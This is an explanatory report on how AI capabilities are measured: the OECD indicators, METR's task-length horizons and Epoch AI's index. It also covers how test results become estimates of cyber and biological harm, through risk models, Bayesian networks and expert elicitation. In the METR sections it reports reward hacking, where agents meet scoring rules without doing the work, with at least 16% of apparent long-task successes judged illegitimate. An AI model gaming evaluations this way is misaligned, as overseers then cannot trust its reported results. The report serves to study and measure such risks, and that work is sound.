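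So the objection is a good reason not to replace a judgement with a number, but it is weak when the number is added to the judgement. Much depends on how officials use the two. The critics will have been right if the finance ministry sees only the 70% catch rate and never the inspector's paragraph about frightened staff. Murphy and colleagues kept one question that they thought impossible to define well. They asked experts how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale from a new windscreen wiper to the rise of humans. The experts gave a 32% chance that it would at least equal the impact of the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. The researchers announced beforehand that they would never score the answers, because the question is "inherently subjective", and offered ten prizes of $200 for the best written reasons.

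## How can AI capabilities be placed on a scale and followed over time?

The best score on FrontierMath has reached 88%, so scores can rise by at most 12 more percentage points. A government that wants to compare the AI systems of 2024 with those of 2028 needs a scale that leaves more room for improvement and a unit that keeps its meaning when individual tests are replaced. The OECD has built scales from descriptions of human abilities. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the time a task takes a human expert. Epoch AI derives a scale from the pattern of scores across dozens of benchmarks.

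### Nine abilities, five levels

The OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to get comments from researchers and officials before publishing a full version. The indicators cover nine abilities taken from human psychology: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence. Labour economists usually study automation by dividing jobs into tasks. In *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the OECD explains that it chose abilities instead because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and most of them need several abilities at once.

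A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped build a five-level scale for each ability. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as finding information with Google Search. At level 5, AI would match every aspect of the human ability. The levels are ordered by how difficult tasks are for AI, which may differ from how difficult they are for people. Each step is meant to mark a qualitative difference, not a fixed amount of progress, so a move from level 2 to level 3 in vision may represent less progress than the same move in language.

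The experts rated AI at the highest level on the scale where it performs robustly and reliably. Ideally they would have used formal tests taken by both people and machines, but for many abilities no such test exists. They used benchmarks where they could, mostly for the middle levels, along with competitions and studies of individual systems. For the upper levels they sometimes had no solid measurements and gave their own estimates. Exams written for people, such as the OECD's PISA tests for 15-year-olds, have occasionally served as evidence, but the OECD values them mainly as models for new AI tests.

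In its summary of the indicators, the OECD describes each level by what AI systems can do "accurately and consistently", so a striking demonstration doesn't count as an ability. Suppose a system translates nine contracts well and invents a clause in the tenth. Anyone relying on it would have to check all ten, so for most work purposes it can't yet translate contracts. The rating describes the state of the art as a whole, and a particular product may lack some of the abilities included in that level.

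The OECD placed AI between level 2 and level 3 across the nine scales. It finalised the ratings in November 2024, so they were seven months old when it published them.

In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales. The weaknesses that the OECD acknowledges include overlap between the abilities, inconsistent use of benchmarks, and no clear treatment of systems in which several AI agents work together. Probably the most serious is that some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert. Most people can't draft a patent or compose a fugue, so the same level can be a modest achievement on one scale and a remarkable one on another. Evidence is also much thinner for social interaction and creativity than for language and vision, which have had benchmarks for decades. (The OECD's technical report contains a tenth scale, for consciousness,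 which the beta version left out.)

The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, followed by a monthly survey of experts. It also planned a workshop that year to identify the levels that lack an adequate test, and intended to start work on new tests in 2027. It opened an online repository where researchers can submit benchmarks, which the OECD and its experts review for use in later ratings. In a call for evidence, the team named keeping the indicators up to date as one of its two priorities for 2026. It does not appear to have published new ratings since, or any report of the workshop. The OECD wanted the indicators to be understandable, relevant to policy, comprehensive and responsive to progress, and it has so far been least successful at making them responsive to progress.

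### From abilities to occupations

The team's other priority for 2026 was to link the indicators to jobs, and it has published results. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares what occupations require in each of the nine areas with what AI can do. The resulting AI Capability Gap index covers roughly 900 occupations, according to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026). A low gap means that AI is close to having the abilities an occupation needs, so the occupation is more exposed.

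In a simplified example with invented levels, AI is at level 3 in language, level 2 in social interaction and level 2 in manipulation. A payroll clerk needs levels 3, 2 and 1, so AI meets every requirement and the gap is zero. A nurse needs levels 3, 4 and 4, which leaves gaps of 0, 2 and 2, or 1.3 on average. (A plain average is only one way to combine the gaps.) If the OECD then raised AI's rating in social interaction to level 3, the nurse's average gap would fall to 1.0. The gaps would also shrink for teachers, negotiators and everyone else whose work demands more than level 2 in social interaction, so one outdated rating can distort the results for hundreds of occupations.

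Averages also hide the pattern of the gaps. If AI falls three levels short of what an occupation requires in one ability, the average gap is the same as if it fell one level short in each of three abilities. In the first case, AI might take over much of the work and leave the rest to people, while in the second it might do none of the work well enough. The OECD recognises that exposure has several dimensions, since some occupations are exposed mostly to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

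The OECD finds that AI's current abilities are closest to those required in occupations that involve routine information processing, administration and tasks that can be reduced to rules. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative support is the closest. The occupations furthest from AI's abilities require contextual judgement, understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

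The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, found that exposure indices vary widely by method. Older measures of computerisation showed high exposure among low-paid workers in routine jobs, while recent ones based on AI capabilities show it in analytical, administrative and managerial work. Administrative jobs also score high on the OECD's measure, but its finding about complex decisions fits less well with high exposure for managers. A labour ministry could reasonably act first on the occupations that several indices rate as highly exposed.

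Exposure also does not necessarily lead to job loss, though the two are easily confused. The OECD writes that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation, changes within organisations and social choice. Even where the gap is small, a clerk could keep the job and handle twice as many cases. InvestmentNews nevertheless told its readers that the OECD had identified the workers who face "the most immediate displacement risk". In the same article, an economist at the brokerage LPL Financial argues that efficiency gains can even increase the demand for labour.

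### Task length as a unit

METR's time horizon is narrower and much more precise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced it in March 2025, using a 50% success rate. The original suite had 170 tasks, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded it to 228. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check.

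METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Staff check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring rule without doing the work, and correct the scores. The process takes at least one or two weeks for each model.

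The agent usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. METR fits a logistic curve, which has the shape of a flattened S, to these results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the expression in the inner brackets is zero and P is one half. The logarithms have base 2, so each doubling of task length changes that expression by one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average value of b as roughly 0.6.

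An agent with h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6 has about a 23% chance of completing a 240-minute task, because the task is two doublings longer than the horizon and P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)). The 80% horizon is the task length at which P = 0.8. The odds of success there are four to one, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 puts the 80% horizon 2.31 doublings below 60 minutes, at about 12 minutes. The same curve gives the other values below.

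| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 18 seconds | 99% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 8% |

"This agent can do one-hour tasks" and "this agent can do 12-minute tasks" may describe the same system, measured at different success rates. An official who requires near-certainty, say for software that controls a power grid, would need a figure in seconds. METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

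METR also warns against other misreadings. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish much faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so an employee who knows it well might need far less than two hours. The 50% success rate also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task at the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

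### How long is the horizon now?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) cites in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

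Time horizons are much shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR's summary of public models in early 2026, which gives horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and about an hour and a half at 80%. This eightfold difference corresponds to a slope of about 0.46 in the formula, shallower than the earlier average. METR judged that developers' unreleased models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and three to four hours at 80%. Because METR publishes horizons only for public models, a government that follows the chart learns of the most advanced capabilities late.

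Estimates of the doubling time for task length have also fallen. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. The United Nations panel more recently gave a figure of 4.6 months, and The Information reports 3.6 months for METR's latest update. Over a year, task length grows a little more than threefold if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

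The newest values are uncertain, and in May 2026 METR warned about estimates beyond 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Once a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its curve depends on those 31, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can move the horizon by days. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks also give agents more opportunity to cheat. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

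METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage. But Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Timing enough experts on week-long tasks would be slow and expensive. The estimate of "about a work week" is therefore good evidence that the best models have gone well past two working days, but only weak evidence for any exact number of hours.

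Even the measured times are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in them could lower the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found an error in the other direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes tasks that some experts failed look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raises horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a consistent error in the times, as large as the usual difference between two people's times, would shift horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3.

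The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that affects all models alike moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. A government can therefore rely on the trend more than on any single horizon. The slope could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, which would make the long tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

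AI progress may be uneven even when the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human time, grows steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time adds the same difficulty for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, each doubling added roughly the same difficulty, as METR assumes, so the past year's doublings are easier to compare with one another than with some earlier ones.

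All of this concerns work that a computer can check. In the November update METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. The models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it had rated the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". But there are few such tasks, and METR can't yet draw a trend through them.

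### Many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, doesn't require data on how long tasks take humans. Epoch AI borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. If nearly all the pupils who sat both exam A and exam B did worse on B, then B is probably harder, and 60% on B deserves more credit than 60% on A. Similarly, Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models that have taken several benchmarks.

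The formula has the same S-shape as METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Software estimates every C, D and a together by finding the values that best fit all the scores. In Epoch AI's method, difficulty therefore depends entirely on how AI models perform, whereas METR measures a task's difficulty by timing people on it before any AI system attempts it.

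A benchmark's slope shows how well it separates models of similar ability. WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. A model at 150 on the index is expected to score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, compared with 39% and 25% for a model at 140. Far above or below 145, neither benchmark separates models well, so the index relies on harder or easier ones. It can therefore continue after individual benchmarks reach their ceiling. A model must score between 10% and 90% on at least four benchmarks to be placed on the index.

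The numbers are a convention. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed a temperature scale by the freezing and boiling points of water. It then places every other model relative to those two, with a 90% range of uncertainty. A model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130, just as 23 °C isn't 15% hotter than 20 °C.

The index takes little work to produce because Epoch AI can use existing scores, and it covers far more models than METR has time to test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, argues that the method can also detect rapid accelerations in AI progress. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, disputes the assumption behind such uses, arguing that benchmark scores may only rank models, not show how much better one is than another. If so, nobody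 can use the scores to tell whether progress is speeding up.

The objection has merit, because distances on the scale depend on the S-curve that Epoch AI chose, and a curve of another shape would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. Hours of human work are a unit that exists outside the model, although Fithian's result shows that they don't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. A claim that progress has accelerated is therefore more convincing if it holds on both measures. Epoch AI itself says the idea that a single number can capture capability is over-simplified.

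### What an official can learn from each

| | OECD indicators | METR time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | A level from 1 to 5 for each of nine abilities | Length of task at a 50% or 80% success rate | Points, with two models fixed at 130 and 150 |
| Source of difficulty | Experts' descriptions of levels | Time human experts take | Scores of AI models |
| Coverage | Mental, social and physical abilities | Mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Whatever the benchmarks test |
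| Newest evidence | November 2024 | November 2026 | Periodic updates as scores come in |

An education ministry that wants to know which skills schools should still teach will get more from the OECD's levels than from hours or points, because the levels describe abilities in words that teachers also use. They also show when a system is strong in language but weak in manipulation, which a single score would average away. METR's trend is more useful to a ministry that has to plan for a date. If agents can do one-day tasks now and the length doubles every four months, they should reach one-week tasks (five working days) in about nine months, if the trend holds. The index points are hardest to explain to a minister, and they are most useful for ranking models, including many that METR never tests. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how good the best models are. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2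 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

The three also go out of date in different ways. The OECD's descriptions should last, since human abilities change slowly, but its ratings age with every new model. At the UN panel's rate, the length of task that AI can complete has grown more than thirtyfold since the OECD closed its evidence. Nobody can tell from the published ratings whether that moved AI up one level, two or none. METR's numbers are recent, but models became too capable for its set of tasks about 14 months after the first paper. METR also revises its figures, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected them. The index adds benchmarks and recalculates all its scores together, so a model's score can change without a new test. An official who writes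 any of these numbers into a plan should record the version and the date, as people do with estimates of economic growth.

None of the three is a measure of risk. The OECD's nine abilities come from psychology and have no level for growing a pathogen or breaking into a bank. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and METR tends to prioritise models whose results will inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI, but a model's time horizon is the same whether its owner restricts access to it or anyone can download it.

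Misuse can require a lower success rate than useful work, because a criminal who can retry after each failure needs only one success, while a hospital needs software that works nearly every time. The agent in the worked example succeeds on 23% of four-hour tasks. If its attempts were independent, it would have a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. They aren't fully independent, since GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, but repetition still helps attackers wherever failure has little consequence for them and goes unnoticed.

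The OECD's requirement of consistent performance is therefore sensible for a ministry that wants to know which jobs AI could do, but too strict for a security agency. On such a scale, an AI system that produced a working cyberattack in one attempt out of twenty would not count as able to produce one. METR's 50% horizon would give an earlier warning, and a security agency would have reason to ask for the 10% horizon as well, which is about 12 and a half hours when h = 60 minutes and b = 0.6.

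## How can a test result be turned into an estimate of harm?

Suppose METR did publish a 10% horizon, and it showed that a new model completes 12-hour hacking tasks once in ten tries. The security agency still wouldn't know how much harm to expect, because that also depends on how many criminals want to attempt such attacks, whether they can access the model, how well their targets defend themselves, and how much a successful attack costs the victim.

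Analysts turn a test score into an estimate of harm by building a risk model, which describes the steps from an AI capability to a harm and gives a probability or quantity for each step. Engineers have used such models for nuclear plants since the 1970s. Researchers published some of the first detailed ones for AI in 2025, and most of the AI work so far concerns cyberattacks.

### Attempts, stages and damage

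Take a type of cyberattack on small companies, with invented numbers throughout. A hundred criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, which is 1,000 attempts. An attempt has four stages and must get through all of them. Half of the attempts pass the first stage, 40% of those pass the second, 20% of those pass the third, and half of the remainder pass the last:

1,000 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 successful attacks

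At $1 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $20 million a year.

Suppose a new AI model raises the success rate of the third stage from 0.2 to 0.4. Successful attacks double to 40, and the expected loss doubles to $40 million. If the model also makes attacks cheap enough that criminals attempt 2,000 a year, the loss doubles again to $80 million. The third stage has the most room for improvement, because raising its success rate to 1 would multiply the original loss by five, while doing the same for the first stage would only double it. Evaluators deciding which capability to test should therefore look first at the stage where most attackers fail.

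A test of the AI model provides good evidence about some of these inputs and hardly any about others.

| Input | What a model test can show | What someone has to learn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Whether less skilled people could now take part | How many want to, and what deters them |
| Attempts per attacker | How much time AI saves on each attempt | Running costs and the risk of arrest |
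| Success at each stage | Whether AI can do the technical work | How well real targets defend themselves |
| Damage per success | Very little | Insurance claims and victims' reports |
| Access to the AI model | How often its safeguards fail | Whether attackers have an equally good alternative |

The $40 million figure assumes that every attacker can use the model freely. If safeguards kept three quarters of them from using it, and those attackers continued without it, the average success rate at the third stage would be 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.25. The expected loss would then be $25 million, so the safeguards would prevent three quarters of the added harm. The model's capability score would be the same with or without the safeguards.

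The calculation leaves out how people react. A profitable attack attracts imitators, and companies that lose money buy better defences, so a change in one input eventually changes the others.

### Revising the estimate when evidence arrives

When a new test result comes in, the agency has to decide which numbers to change and by how much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends Bayesian networks for this. It begins with the limits that AI developers have set for their own models. Amazon's framework refers to "material uplift" and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift". Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Jackson and colleagues object that such adjectives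 let the developer decide what counts. They also criticise yes-or-no limits, which treat a model just below the line as safe, and limits that don't specify whether the user is a novice or an expert.

Their most serious criticism is that many developers use existing AI models as the baseline for a new model, instead of what people could do without AI. If, for illustration, each release raised the existing risk by 10%, no single release would look alarming, but eight releases would more than double the risk.

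A few developers have used numbers to set risk thresholds. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later removed this criterion, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why.

A Bayesian network is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which variables influence which. Each variable has a list of possible states and a probability for each state. Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Its variables include how well AI writes, how well it tailors messages to the recipient, how far it has increased the number of attacks, and defenses such as email filtering. Its output is the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

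A version with only two variables can show how evidence changes the result. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI researched the targets and wrote the phishing messages. It got 54% of recipients to click, about as many as human experts did, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI tools criminals use match that 54% rate, and a 70% chance that they do no better than ordinary phishing. (These probabilities and the test's accuracy below are invented.) The expected click rate is then 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.7 × 0.12, or about 25%.

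Next, a laboratory tests the tools, and they pass. Tools as good as the experts would pass this test 80% of the time, and weaker ones 20% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the tools are that good becomes

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

and the expected click rate rises to about 39%. The estimate moves only part of the way to 54% because weaker tools sometimes pass too. The calculation also works in reverse. If investigators knew only that an employee had clicked, the probability that the tools were as good as the experts would rise from 30% to about 66%. A full network does the same for dozens of variables at once, and officials can use it to find out which one affects the result most.

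Jackson and colleagues have built only small "toy" networks so far. They found enough information for these in reports from industry, governments and academia, but extracting and combining it will take much more work. On some subjects, such as incidents in which attackers used AI, little or no data exist. The number of phishing attacks that an industry group recorded rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025, but the totals don't show how much of that increase is due to AI. Companies that sell security products may exaggerate threats in the reports that analysts use as a baseline. There is also no standard method for converting a test result into a probability, so somebody had to supply the 80% and the 20% in the example.

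### Asking experts what a score means

For now those numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical estimates, and their uncertainty, from specialists. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, first tried it on a single stage of an attack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware for an attack on a large company. The experts were told to assume that the chance was 25% without AI. They then considered five Cybench competition tasks in order of difficulty, measured by how long the fastest human team had taken. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve.

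The experts worked in two groups. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it within their group and then revised it, with 15 minutes for each task. Their revised estimates were as follows.

| Fastest human time on the hardest task AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
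| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

In a risk model like the one above, group A's last answer would nearly triple the expected loss, while group B's would raise it by about half, even though both groups were looking at the same test result. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have little technical skill, so a model that can solve such hard tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought that competition tasks were too tidy to show much about real attacks, in which many problems interact, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

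Only five experts answered the question about the hardest task. They had already heard the others in their group explain their views on the earlier tasks, so their answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time. The disagreement is still informative, because the groups disagree about what competition tasks show, and another hundred of those tasks wouldn't resolve that. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do realistic tasks with and without AI.

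### Nine models of cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete scenarios, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by states. Each scenario combines the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. The stages of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. The team first estimated every input for a world without useful AI, then asked how the inputs would change if attackers had unrestricted use of AI that could solve every task in a benchmark up to a certain difficulty. Besides Cybench, the team used BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

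Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They considered one scenario, ransomware against small companies, in which attackers lock or steal data and demand payment. Even this required up to 50 estimates from each expert, for ten inputs at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Then they discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and ran them through the model to produce a range of possible losses. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, SaferAI says one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

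For the other eight scenarios, an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts. On the ransomware scenario, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates compounds these differences, so if three quantities are each 70% too low, the total is 97% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

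It isn't clear that the human experts were right, though. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that human groups also diverge on these questions, and that nobody has yet solved how to check simulated experts against real outcomes. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked the baseline. Experts whose best guess is far from everyone else's ought to give wider ranges, and Murray and colleagues measured how closely each expert followed this pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.08, which is almost none, to 0.8.

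The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts explained the decreases by saying that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cuts off the rare, very large losses and so lowers the average. The lower estimates are therefore partly due to a flaw in the method.

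Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their results are more useful for comparing parts of the same model. In the ransomware scenario, for example, the stage at which attackers most often fail changes as AI improves, and a company could use this to decide where to strengthen its defences. The estimates for "current" AI are out of date. They assume an AI that solves 55% of Cybench, but the best score had reached 82% by the end of 2025. The estimates for AI that solves every task are now probably more relevant, but the experts were least certain about them.

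An expected loss can also hide the outcome that worries a government most. Twenty attacks that cost $1 million each have the same expected loss as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 billion disaster, but only the disaster would overwhelm a country's hospitals or banks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, therefore includes the chance of a very large attack. It covers software that spreads by itself and destroys data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. GovAI estimates that worst-case versions of those two attacks could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. The main obstacle for attackers is a rare kind of exploit, so GovAI asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop one. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance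 of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, but a developer can test for this condition before it releases a model.

### Biological risk, where there are no cases to count

Cybersecurity experts can consult decades of incident records. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), no such records exist for sophisticated modern biological attacks, because there have been effectively no attempts. The paper recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, since someone who can interpret a biology benchmark may know little about what stops an attacker.

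In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

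Taken at face value, 0.3% means one such epidemic in about 330 years, and 1.5% means one in about 67. The increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people. A health ministry could compare that figure with the number of deaths other spending would prevent, which it can't do with the statement that AI is "lowering the expertise needed".

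The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk in 2028 and how it would change under various safeguards. The answers about safeguards can be more useful than the headline figure. If a package of safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.6% (an invented figure), it would remove three quarters of the increase, and a government could compare that with the package's cost.

The 1.5% figure doesn't isolate the effect of skill in virology. If AI matches top virologists, it will probably also be better at planning, finding suppliers and much else, and the experts may have taken this into account. The figure is therefore a reasonable warning of what to expect if AI passes the test, but weaker evidence that blocking answers to virology questions would bring the risk back to 0.3%.

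The Forecasting Research Institute was later able to check some forecasts against a randomised trial, run by Active Site, of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. A single trial can't show who forecasts better in general, but this one is a reason not to rely on subject specialists alone.

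The participants also said that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect the chance of an outbreak to double. In a simple chain, making one stage five times as likely to succeed makes the whole harm five times as likely. Doubling would result if only a quarter of the risk depended on that stage, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The participants evidently thought that most of the danger came from accidents or from people who already have the skills, or that other obstacles would remain even with better laboratory technique.

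### Indices that skip the chain

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, combines capability and safety benchmark scores directly into risk indices, without modelling attackers, attempts or damage. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its platform in 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Over a year, its risk indices rose by 17% to 50%, depending on the area. In August 2026, after the second version of the platform came out, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported a severalfold rise.

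A very simple index of this kind would multiply a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. (The formula and scores here are invented.) A model that scores 60 on capability and fails to refuse 20% of harmful requests gets 12 points. If its successor scores 90 and refuses as often, it gets 18, an increase of 50%.

But the points have no unit. In the cyberattack example, better AI at the third stage doubled the loss, while the same improvement at a stage where attackers already nearly always succeed would have changed almost nothing. An index can rise by the same amount in both cases. A formula with different weights could also rank the same two models in the opposite order. When the index has a new version, officials should check whether the tests or weights changed before they attribute a severalfold rise to the models.

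Such indices still have practical advantages. Concordia can apply the same tests to every developer, including those that publish little about safety, and repeat them regularly, whereas SaferAI needed eight weeks of experts' time for one scenario. A regulator with a small staff could use an index to decide which models to examine first, then build a risk model for the few that stand out. The regulator couldn't judge from the index alone whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

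### False precision

Many people distrust all such numbers because nobody has ever observed the events they describe, and they see a figure like "1.5%" as an opinion made to look precise. Multiplying several of these numbers adds to the uncertainty. Suppose each of the four stage probabilities in the $20 million example is equally likely to be half or double the best guess, which gives 16 equally likely combinations. In six of them the errors cancel out, and in eight the loss is off by a factor of four. In the last two it is $1.25 million or $320 million. The average of all 16 is about $49 million, because doubling a probability raises the loss by more than halving it lowers it. An official who multiplies the best guesses will therefore get a figure that is too low as well as uncertain.

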